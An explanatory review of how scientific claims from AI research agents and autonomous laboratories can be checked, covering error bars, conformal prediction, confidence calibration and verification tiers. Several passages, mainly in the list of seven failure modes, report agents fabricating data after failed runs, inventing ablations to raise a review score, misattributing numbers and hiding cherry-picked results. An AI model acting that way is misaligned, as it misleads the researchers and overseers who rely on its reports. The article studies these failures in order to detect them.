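# Checking the scientific claims of AI research agents with uncertainty quantification, neurosymbolic constraints and epistemic provenance

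## What has to be checked when an AI agent reports a scientific result?

An AI research agent is a program, built on a large language model, that chooses its next action and calls tools to carry it out. Given a goal, it can search the literature, write and run code, plan an experiment, pass the plan to laboratory robots and draft the paper. An agentic workflow is a chain of research steps in which one or more agents decide what happens next. In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots or instruments run them, and the results guide the next choice.

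Automated research is older than language models. Ross King built a robot scientist named Adam, which in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). His second robot, Eve, now works with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that Eve has made new findings about brewer's yeast with minimal human intervention. Robots and AI now run experiments around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

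*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a community roadmap that Oak Ridge National Laboratory led and published in July, states: "We can now generate candidate discoveries faster than we can verify them." *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that science built its existing safeguards around human contributors, whom others could question and sanction, but questioning and sanctioning do not work on an agent.

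Researchers are trying three kinds of automatic check. Uncertainty quantification attaches a probability, interval or error rate to a result to show how far off it could be. Neurosymbolic constraints are explicit rules, run by ordinary code or logic, that test whether a neural model's plan or conclusion conflicts with something already known. Epistemic provenance records the data, steps and tools behind a result and labels how each claim is known, to show what evidence the claim rests on. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues judge that early versions of all three exist but are "not yet standard components of autonomous workflows".

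### One loop, from hypothesis to reported result

A real experiment shows where checks would be needed. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein in an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells.

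GPT-5 began each turn of the loop by proposing a plate of 78 recipes, with four copies of each. A validation schema, ordinary code that defines a valid experiment, then checked the layout, controls, number of copies and volumes. Ginkgo's software turned the approved plate into instructions for robots, which mixed and incubated the reactions and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 received the yields as a data file, wrote a notebook entry with its observations and new hypotheses, and designed the next plate. In six months, the loop ran 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over six rounds. The headline result is a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best of $698.

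People still prepared and loaded the reagents, bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, and reformulated stock solutions after early plates showed a spread of more than 40% between copies of the same recipe. Before the fourth round they changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract, and in that round they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the preprint reporting the previous record. Cost and yield then improved sharply, but with so many changes at once, the results cannot show which of them was responsible. The headline figure of "40% cheaper" also comes from reactions in 2-millilitre tubes, the format of the earlier record. In the small wells where the robots ran the search, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein (0.29 grams per litre against 3.04). Smith and colleagues disclose all of this, but a reader could not infer it from the headline figure alone.

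The unit to check is therefore the claim, meaning a single statement in an agent's output that can be true or false and that someone can check separately from the rest.

### Verification and validation

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether a workflow was built and carried out correctly, from validation, which means checking whether its result corresponds to physical reality.

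The protein figures show the difference between verification and validation. The earlier record of $698 per gram comes from dividing a cost of $1,676 per litre of reaction by a yield of 2.4 grams per litre. Redoing the division is verification, and so is confirming that the robots dispensed what the plan listed. Finding out whether another laboratory that mixes the new recipe will get 3 grams per litre is validation, and it can't be done by re-reading the files.

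The roadmap treats validation as harder than verification in the physical sciences, because a simulation is a poor substitute for an experiment. It also warns that an agent can reason soundly from false assumptions about the world, so it recommends independent measurements that the agent does not control for actions with serious consequences. Ding and colleagues use "verification" more loosely to cover both questions, so their ranking of verification signals, discussed below, includes validation in the roadmap's sense.

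### Seven ways a reported result can be wrong

The documented failures fall into seven groups, which need different remedies. A check that detects one kind of failure may miss another.

1. The step was never run. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, found agents that hit errors or slow code and then filled the output files with hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves. One agent wrote a nearly complete quantum simulation, skipped its main stage, and drew the figures from exponential formulas with preset constants. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses with the same pattern: after a failed run, the agent generates placeholder data and reports as if the analysis had worked. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one component of a method to see what it contributed. The writing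 agent often invented them, and its review score went up. An explicit order not to invent data did not reliably stop it unless it also had enough real results to work from.

2. The output was misreported. Here the experiment ran, but the paper attaches its number to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers by nine agents, of which only 21 had passed a benchmark's integrity audit. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the number is no defence, since it accepted 87 to 95% of these misplaced values.

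3. The plan broke a physical or safety limit. A robot cannot draw liquid from an empty well, and a run that goes ahead anyway yields data about something other than the plan. The wet-laboratory system in Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* addresses this with a digital twin, a continuously updated software model of the bench. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the work, the software looks for needle collisions, empty draws and mismatched containers before any command reaches the robot.

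4. The measurement was misread. In the same laboratory, 张 reports, a screen against the protein myoglobin seemed to have turned up better molecules. Controls then showed that the molecules did not recognise the target at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Other misreadings start upstream of the instrument: *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups, any of which can leave a clean-looking reading of the wrong thing.

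5. The confidence was too high. Many laboratories rely on surrogate models, cheap statistical models that predict the outcome of an expensive experiment. Ding and colleagues point out that such a model's confidence reflects how often it was right on similar cases, and nothing in the number flags a case unlike any it has seen. For open-ended scientific reasoning, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the calibration of confidence, meaning its agreement with how often the statements prove right, as an unsolved problem.

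6. The result was picked from many attempts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Once the investigator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Every number in such a report can be genuine.

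7. The finding was not new. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a model for generating materials whose showcase compound, critics argued, had the same structure as a phase known for decades. That phase was already in the model's training data.

A complete record of the run would expose reported steps that never happened, misplaced numbers and hidden selection, but it would help much less with the other errors. A log cannot establish that an instrument reading means what the agent takes it to mean, or that nobody has made the same material before. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise say that when their number checker certifies a value, the recorded files support that value, but the experiment behind it may still be unsound.

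### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent controls a furnace rated to 1,100 °C. It tries 40 changes to a recipe for synthesising a solid compound and then reports three claims.

- Claim A: X-ray diffraction shows the best sample to be 62% target phase by weight.
- Claim B: raising the temperature from 800 to 900 °C raised the yield (p = 0.03).
- Claim C: the phase is new, because a database search found no match.

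Here, a phase is a solid with a particular crystal structure. X-ray diffraction identifies phases by the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays. Software then fits candidate structures to the measured peaks and estimates how much of each the sample contains. The p-value in Claim B means that if temperature had no effect on the yield, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

All seven errors could occur in this short report. If one of the 40 recipes called for 1,150 °C, the plan exceeded the furnace's rating, and the product was made either at a different temperature or at some risk to the furnace. For Claim A, the scan may never have taken place, or the 62% may belong to a different sample. The software may have confused two similar structures. Or the figure may be roughly right, but the agent may have left out a margin of error of fifteen points.

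Claim B looks the most scientific of the three, but a reader can't see its weakness from the sentence alone. If the agent tested each of its 40 changes separately and none had any effect, it should still expect about one result as good as p = 0.03 by chance. Judging whether this result is a chance finding requires information about the other 39 attempts, which the claim doesn't mention. Claim C could fail because the database is incomplete, or because the "new" phase is a more ordered version of a known one, which is roughly what happened to the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory.

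### Why a machine can settle a proof but not most claims about matter

Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in eight tiers, using two criteria. The first is soundness, which is whether a claim that passes the check must be true. The second is resistance to gaming, which is whether an agent can pass the check without having justified the claim.

| Tier | What decides whether a claim passes | Typical field |
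|---|---|---|
| I | A formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can execute | Coding agents |
| III | A physical measurement or a simulator | Self-driving laboratories, physics |
| IV | A cited source | Literature synthesis |
| V | A proxy score or a learned reward | Loops that optimise an internal metric |
| VI | The judgement of a human expert | Human–AI collaboration |
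| VII | Agreement among agents, or logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | Language models as judges |

The strongest check is a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however persuasive the accompanying prose. But someone has to translate the informal conjecture into Lean's language, and Lean cannot check whether that translation is faithful. A program test is slightly weaker because it shows what the program does only on the inputs it covers.

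Both checks work because they examine a string of symbols, which the machine can inspect in full. For a sample in a furnace, the machine has only instrument readings. Ding and colleagues describe what a physical measurement leaves unchecked. It does not establish that the quantity measured represents the property of interest, or that the finding holds outside the range tested. It cannot reveal a feature that none of the instruments can detect. It also does not test the agent's explanation of why the experiment worked, so an agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still attribute the result to an unsupported mechanism.

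The ladder grades single claims, and often parts of claims, so one report can span several tiers. In the furnace example, it is a Tier III fact that the diffractometer recorded a certain pattern. The statement that the sample is 62% target phase is a fallible interpretation of that pattern. Glassy material, for instance, produces no sharp peaks and can be left out of the percentage altogether. A program can recompute the p-value in Claim B from the table of yields, which is a Tier II check, and a balance can confirm the yields themselves. Neither check establishes the causal claim made by the word "raised". Claim C rests on a search of sources, which is Tier IV at best, and an empty search result is primarily evidence about what the database contains. Ding and colleagues think the recurring mistake in the literature is to treat the unchecked parts of a report as credible because of its best-checked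 part. In the example, a reader impressed by a real diffraction pattern may accept the novelty claim beside it without checking it.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that a computer can test candidates in mathematics and program search at negligible cost, often as soon as they appear, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Automation only partly helps because, as Google DeepMind notes, cell lines still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that software improves when code becomes easy to produce because every version faces strong tests. In much of empirical science, it argues, the equivalent tests are controls, perturbations and independent replications, and an agent that speeds up the analysis without running them will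 mostly produce plausible positive results. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *AI for Science* also ask how to act on claims for which the true answer may never become available.

The ranking is limited because it orders checks by how hard they are to fool, not by how many errors they catch. A crystallographer's inspection of the diffraction pattern behind Claim A is a Tier VI check, three tiers below the instrument and two below a citation. Yet Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that automated characterisation has gone wrong in ways that human inspection would have caught. Human inspection may therefore be the better check for a misread measurement, despite its lower rank.

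## How do the models in a laboratory put error bars on a result?

The figure of 62% in Claim A does not come from the language model. Fitting software calculates it from the diffraction pattern, and the agent copies it into the report. Many of the numbers in an autonomous laboratory arise this way, from ordinary statistical models, and their error bars have to come from those models too. (How well a language model judges its own answers is a separate problem.)

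An error bar usually combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is measurement noise, the scatter between readings of the same recipe. The other is ignorance due to scarce data, since many answers remain plausible when nobody has tried a similar recipe. Repeating an experiment averages out the noise, but a hundred repeats at 800 °C reveal very little about what happens at 1,000 °C.

### The Gaussian process

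The Gaussian process is the standard surrogate model in materials laboratories, according to Wakabayashi and Otsuka's (2026) review, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*. A Gaussian process starts with many possible curves and gives most weight to those that pass near the readings. The error bar is narrow where the heavily weighted curves agree.

The user describes the starting population with a prior mean m, the result to expect before any experiment, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the results at conditions x and x′ go together. A common kernel is

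k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which results stay similar. Each reading equals the true response plus random noise of variance σ². After n readings y, the prediction for a new condition x* is a bell curve with

mean = m + k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here K holds the covariances among the measured conditions, k* holds those between the measured conditions and the new one, and I is the identity matrix. The mean starts at its prior value and moves towards nearby readings. The variance also starts at its prior value, and each relevant reading reduces it.

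With one reading, the matrices become single numbers. If the prior variance is 1, the covariance between the measured and new conditions is 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.1, the variance at the new condition falls to 1 − 0.8²/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.42. The predicted mean there moves by 0.8/1.1, or about 73%, of the gap between the reading and the prior mean.

In the furnace example, suppose the agent first expects a yield of 50%, give or take 10 percentage points, so one unit is 10 points. The model's length scale is 75 °C, and its only reading so far is 65% at 800 °C. The covariance between the yields at 800 and 850 °C is then 0.8. The model predicts a yield of 61% at 850 °C, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

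The same formula separates measurement noise from uncertainty due to missing data. Repeating the measurement at 800 °C endlessly would remove the noise, but it would lower the variance at 850 °C only from 0.42 to 0.36. The remaining 0.36 comes from the 50-degree gap, and only a reading closer to 850 °C can reduce it.

The variance formula also does not contain y, the measured values. With the kernel settings fixed, the width of the error bar depends on where the agent has measured and not on what it found, so a surprising reading has the same effect on the width as an expected one at the same point. Software usually refits the settings as data come in, and surprising readings can affect the width only through this refitting.

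### How the error bar picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose what to try next. It fits the surrogate to the data so far, scores every candidate condition, runs the highest-scoring one, adds the result to the data and starts again. A widely used score is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best reading so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The scores in the furnace example after the single reading of 65% are as follows.

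| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 °C (repeat) | 63.6% | 3.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 850 °C | 60.9% | 6.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 900 °C | 55.6% | 9.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 °C | 50.4% | 10.0 points | 0.3 points |

The agent would choose 850 °C, although the model predicts a lower yield there than at 800 °C, because the wider error bar leaves more room for a better result. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a laboratory that used a related score to search four growth settings for carbon nanotubes and found fast-growth conditions within about 100 experiments.

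An error bar that is too narrow misstates the result and steers the robots away from conditions worth trying. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025), which works through a small self-driving laboratory in code, shows an easy way to make this mistake. Leaving the noise term out of its Gaussian process made the predictions over-confident. The paper concludes that it "remains very difficult" to know when a model's uncertainty estimate is reliable.

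Some laboratories instead train several models, called an ensemble, either on random resamples of the same data or with different designs, and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. This works with any kind of model, but *Bgolearn* (2026), a software package for materials optimisation, describes the resampling version as heuristic and says it can make the error bar too wide or too narrow. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their predictions can be close together but wrong.

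### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from the errors a model has actually made. The model can be any kind, including a Gaussian process or an ensemble. The usual version has four steps.

1. Set aside n calibration samples, with known answers, that played no part in building the model.
2. Run the model on each and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the target rate, rounded up.
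4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

For Claim A, suppose the laboratory has weighed out 19 powder mixtures, so it knows how much target phase each contains. For 90% coverage, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7 percentage points, the interval around 62% runs from 55% to 69%.

Step 3 doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If the new sample is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in one of the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. For a 99% target, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee 99%. A finite interval would need at least 99 calibration samples.

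The condition "just like the other 19" is formally called exchangeability. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) defines the calibration and test samples as exchangeable if shuffling them into any order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over samples. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that it is not guaranteed for any particular input. If four-fifths of the samples crystallise well and their intervals are right 98% of the time, the intervals for the remaining fifth can be right only 58% of the time and the average will still be 90%. A reader of Claim A would want to know which group the best sample belongs to.

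The 7 points in the example may also be too low. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated analysis system, Xtalyst, on mixtures of known weight. For ten two-phase mixtures, its estimates of each phase's share were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 26.5 for guessing equal shares. For three four-phase mixtures, it did worse than guessing. Part of the error arises because the software estimates shares of X-ray intensity, not weight. The samples are few, but they do not support treating an automated estimate of 62% as precise.

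### How often the intervals hold on real data

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of conformal intervals in automated diffraction analysis. Xtalyst identifies a crystal structure from a measured pattern, adjusts its dimensions to fit, and predicts its formation energy, a measure of stability. The conformal interval is for the formation energy, not the phase fraction. The team calibrated the intervals on clean structures from a computed database, then checked them on structures Xtalyst had derived from real mineral patterns.

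The intervals were meant to contain the reference energy 90% of the time. On 97 development structures, including those where the analysis had failed, they did so only 54.6% of the time. Coverage was 78.1% on the 64 that had passed the system's own checks, so failed analyses account for a good part of the shortfall. On 127 structures that the team had held back, coverage was 81.1%. Wang and colleagues then recalibrated with 49 structures from real patterns, for which the rule selects the 45th smallest error. Coverage on the held-back structures rose to 95.3%, so the intervals were wider than necessary, which is the safer direction to miss in. Because the reference energies were themselves quantum-mechanical calculations, the test shows whether the intervals remain reliable when the input is measured rather than clean, but not whether the energies match nature.

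Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, found a similar drop without any change from simulation to reality. The surrogate predicts droplet size in microfluidic devices, and all the data come from published experiments. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true value for 91% of test rows drawn at random from the same table, but for only 55% of rows from other publications. The average error in droplet diameter roughly doubled, from 5.3% to 11%, but the intervals did not widen enough to match.

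In both studies, the arithmetic was correct but the calibration samples were wrong. An agent that quotes a 90% interval should therefore also state what data the interval was calibrated on. Zhang looked for a warning sign that a laboratory could compute before taking any measurements in the new setting, but found none that could confirm whether individual predictions were reliable.

### What the error bars catch and what they miss

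A Gaussian process with sensible settings gives wider error bars when it extrapolates along its input variables. At 1,000 °C the standard deviation in the table is back to 10 points, its value before any experiment. The model also helps identify differences that are small compared with the noise. A noise variance of 0.1 means that single readings scatter by about 3.2 points, so the difference between two of them scatters by about 4.5. If Claim B rested on a gain of 3 points, with one reading at each temperature, that gain would be well within the noise.

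The calculation assumes that the form of the model is right, though. Suppose the target phase decomposes at 840 °C. The kernel still treats 850 °C as similar to 800 °C, so the model still predicts 61% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, while the true yield is close to zero. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn of this problem near phase boundaries, where standard kernels smooth over the jump and understate the uncertainty. More data will not necessarily help. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) cites a proof by Hadji and Szabó that, for a large class of true curves, a common way of choosing the length scale produces error regions whose coverage falls to zero.

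A different failure can occur when the real phase is missing from the list of candidates. Chang, Ament and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research*, built a program called CrystalShift that gives a probability for each combination of phases that could explain a pattern. They tested it on three sets of 10,000 simulated patterns with different amounts of noise, grouping its answers by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often each group was right. When the noise differed from the level used for tuning, the gap between the two was 3 to 50 times smaller for CrystalShift than for two neural networks. But every simulated pattern contained only phases from a list of five candidates. CrystalShift divides its probability among the combinations it can build from such a list, so if the real phase is missing, it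 can still give most of the probability to a wrong answer.

Missing candidates are common in practice. Xtalyst found no candidate structure for 42 of 254 held-back mineral patterns, but these failures were at least visible. It made a worse error with a nickel superalloy whose main phase has no entry in the database, retrieving a form of nickel with the wrong crystal structure. A separate symmetry rule flagged the mismatch. Peaks that the fitted phases don't explain can also reveal a missing phase, if a person or program looks for them.

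The model's error bars also miss instrument bias, because a constant bias adds no scatter to the measurements. If a diffractometer overstates the amount of the target phase by 5 points every time, ten repeats at 800 °C will shrink the standard deviation there to 1 point, but around the wrong value. *XMatcher* (2026) notes that even a slightly displaced specimen moves the diffraction peaks that identify a phase. Wang and colleagues found that allowing for such shifts raised the median match between measured and candidate patterns from 0.146 to 0.385 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas removing noise made no measurable difference.

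Conformal prediction can account for a constant bias only if the calibration answers come from a source other than the diffractometer being checked, such as weighed mixtures. Answers from the same diffractometer would hide the 5-point bias. Pooling data across sites adds another problem. *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that laboratories calibrate their equipment differently, which produces systematic variations that current systems cannot reconcile automatically.

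### When the agent chooses its own data

The interval of 55 to 69% in Claim A is unreliable because the claim is about the best of 40 samples. Suppose that all 40 contain the same amount of target phase, and that each reading has a 5% chance of being more than 7 points too high and the same chance of being more than 7 points too low. The interval is then right for 90% of samples. But the agent reports the highest reading, and the chance that at least one of 40 independent readings is more than 7 points too high is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. For the reported sample, the "90%" interval is therefore right only about 13% of the time. Real samples differ, so the effect would be smaller, but the interval would still be right less than 90% of the time. Measuring the chosen sample again helps, because the new reading's random error did not affect the choice.

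A related problem is that Bayesian optimisation picks recipes for which the model predicts good results, and some of those predictions are favourable only because the model is wrong. Because the choice depends on the model, the next recipe is not interchangeable with earlier ones, and the ranking argument behind conformal prediction no longer applies. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) named this dependence feedback covariate shift.

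One fix is to weight the past errors. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that valid intervals are possible in principle however the data are chosen, as long as each past error is weighted in proportion to the probability that the agent would choose that point next. The exact calculation grows factorially with the number of samples, so in practice they approximate it from the last few steps. In simulations that repeatedly selected the points where a Gaussian process's predictions were most uncertain, the weighted intervals kept their target coverage over 70 steps, while standard conformal prediction fell below it.

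With these weights, some intervals in simulated protein design were infinitely wide because the search had moved too far from its past data. The method also requires the probability of each choice. An agent that always takes the top-scoring recipe gives the others a probability of zero, which leaves little or nothing to reweight. So a laboratory would have to build some randomness into its choices. The relation between recipe and result also has to stay fixed, so the method can't be used with an instrument that drifts.

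Adaptive conformal inference avoids these assumptions. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that the method works however the data arise, but that its coverage guarantee then applies only to the average over the whole run. In principle, a method could achieve 90% coverage with infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones the tenth. An average guarantee may be enough for monitoring a long campaign, but it offers little support for a single published figure such as 62%.

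The newest proposal, in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), is to restrict the agent instead of adjusting the interval. The paper notes that using conformal intervals to decide how to act creates a further dependence that voids their guarantee. The method starts from a safe way of choosing experiments for which data already exist. It then calculates how much more likely a new way of choosing can be than the safe one to pick any given action, if the expected rate of violations, such as proposing a protein that cells cannot make, is to stay below a limit set by the user. In tests on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit sometimes improved the search because the agent wasted fewer trials on impossible candidates. The guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, but it assumes that the environment does not change, and it bounds the rate of violations,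 not the error in a measured value.

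## Can a language-model agent tell how likely it is to be right?

Claim C, that the phase from the furnace is new, is written by the language model after a database search, not produced by fitting software. Any confidence attached to it therefore has to come from the model's output or from a program that analyses that output. The same is true of much else in an agent's report, such as its explanation of why the yield rose.

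### Four ways to get a confidence from an agent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities gives a confidence score without running the model again. However, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities. The score also depends on wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", even though they are the same answer.

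Another method is to ask the model for an answer and the percentage chance that the answer is right. This works with any model and adds only a line of text, but no theory explains why the percentage should match the model's accuracy. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The same work found that tuning a model on human feedback could make its reports more overconfident.

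A laboratory can also ask the agent the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning, so that paraphrases count as agreement, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten differently worded answers that all name the same crystal structure have an entropy of zero. If seven name one structure and three name another, the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split.

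Checking agreement between repeated samples works better for single questions than for agents. Taking five samples at each of 20 steps requires 100 generations, and a second run of an experiment is not a fair repeat if the first used up the powder. Deciding whether two actions are equivalent is also harder than deciding whether two sentences are. Setting the furnace to 860 °C instead of 850 °C might make no difference to one compound but ruin another.

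The remaining option is to train a small separate model on records of past runs whose outcomes people have checked. Checking runs takes a lot of work, but the separate model can use signals from the whole run, not just the final answer.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy is expected calibration error. It groups claims by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

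| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40 points | 8 points |

The last column adds up to 22 percentage points, an expected calibration error of 0.22. The agent is overconfident in every group. Its confidence is still informative, since a claim made with 95% confidence is four times as likely to be correct as one made with 60%.

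Now suppose the laboratory replaces each of these figures with 60%. Sixty of the 100 claims are correct, so the calibration error falls to zero. But the laboratory can no longer tell which claims to check first.

The problem is visible in two other measures, AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which claims are correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

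| Forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own figures | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.249 |
| 60% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| The agent's figures, corrected to 80%, 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.192 |

The constant guess has a slightly better Brier score than the overconfident agent. The agent's corrected figures score best, because correction fixes their scale and keeps their ranking. Correction cannot create a useful ranking where there was none, so a low calibration error means little unless ranking is measured too.

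Agents often do badly on ranking. Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and tested how well stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities predicted whether the agent would complete its task. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Stated confidence gave the best result (0.69, for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks) but was close to chance for Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks (0.52).

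### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each is 98% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Real steps are not independent, because each one builds on earlier results, and this can change the figure a lot even if every step is still 98% reliable. If all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs, 98% of runs succeed. If no run contains more than one failure, the twenty 2% risks add up to 40%, and only 60% of runs succeed.

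Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for steps and for whole runs, which they call trajectories. An agent has step-level calibration if, among steps it gives a confidence of p, a fraction p achieve their immediate goal. Trajectory-level calibration applies to the agent's forecast, at each step, of the probability that the whole run will succeed. Among runs that reach step t with a forecast of r, a fraction r must succeed. This must hold separately for every t, because otherwise overconfidence late in a run could cancel out underconfidence at the start.

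A coin toss shows that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated run. Suppose both steps of a two-step task succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, and the run never succeeds. The correct product is

P(run succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

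where q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. An agent's stated confidence in a step need not equal q_t, since the agent may not have noticed an earlier error. The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, so it does not fit agents that can retry.

Lin and colleagues tested these ideas on two tasks. In HotpotQA, an agent has up to six steps to answer questions that require more than one encyclopedia article. In ALFWorld, it has 50 steps to complete a household chore in a simulation, and a built-in planner can check whether a step took the agent further from the goal. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in that step and the probability that the whole run would succeed. The last two columns show the average predicted probability of success for the run minus the actual success rate.

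| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on, although the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. Gemini was the strongest model on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.13 for Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging over a run can hide the rise in overconfidence. The 0.13 for Qwen2.5-32B combines forecasts that were 17 points too low at the first step with forecasts that were 32 points too high at the sixth.

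On ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did. Long runs usually fail, so a forecast based only on the number of steps so far reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' forecasts. Llama's 0.29 is worse than chance because the model tended to give higher probabilities to runs that failed. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts against the known outcomes, the calibration error fell below 0.001 but the AUROC was 0.50, so the corrected forecast was in effect the useless constant guess described above. On HotpotQA, however, where runs last only about three steps, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did.

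The planner also located each run's first mistake. At that step, the average stated confidence was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than one in ten succeeded, because undoing the mistake had used too many of the 50 steps. A person who waited for the agent to express doubt would usually have stepped in too late.

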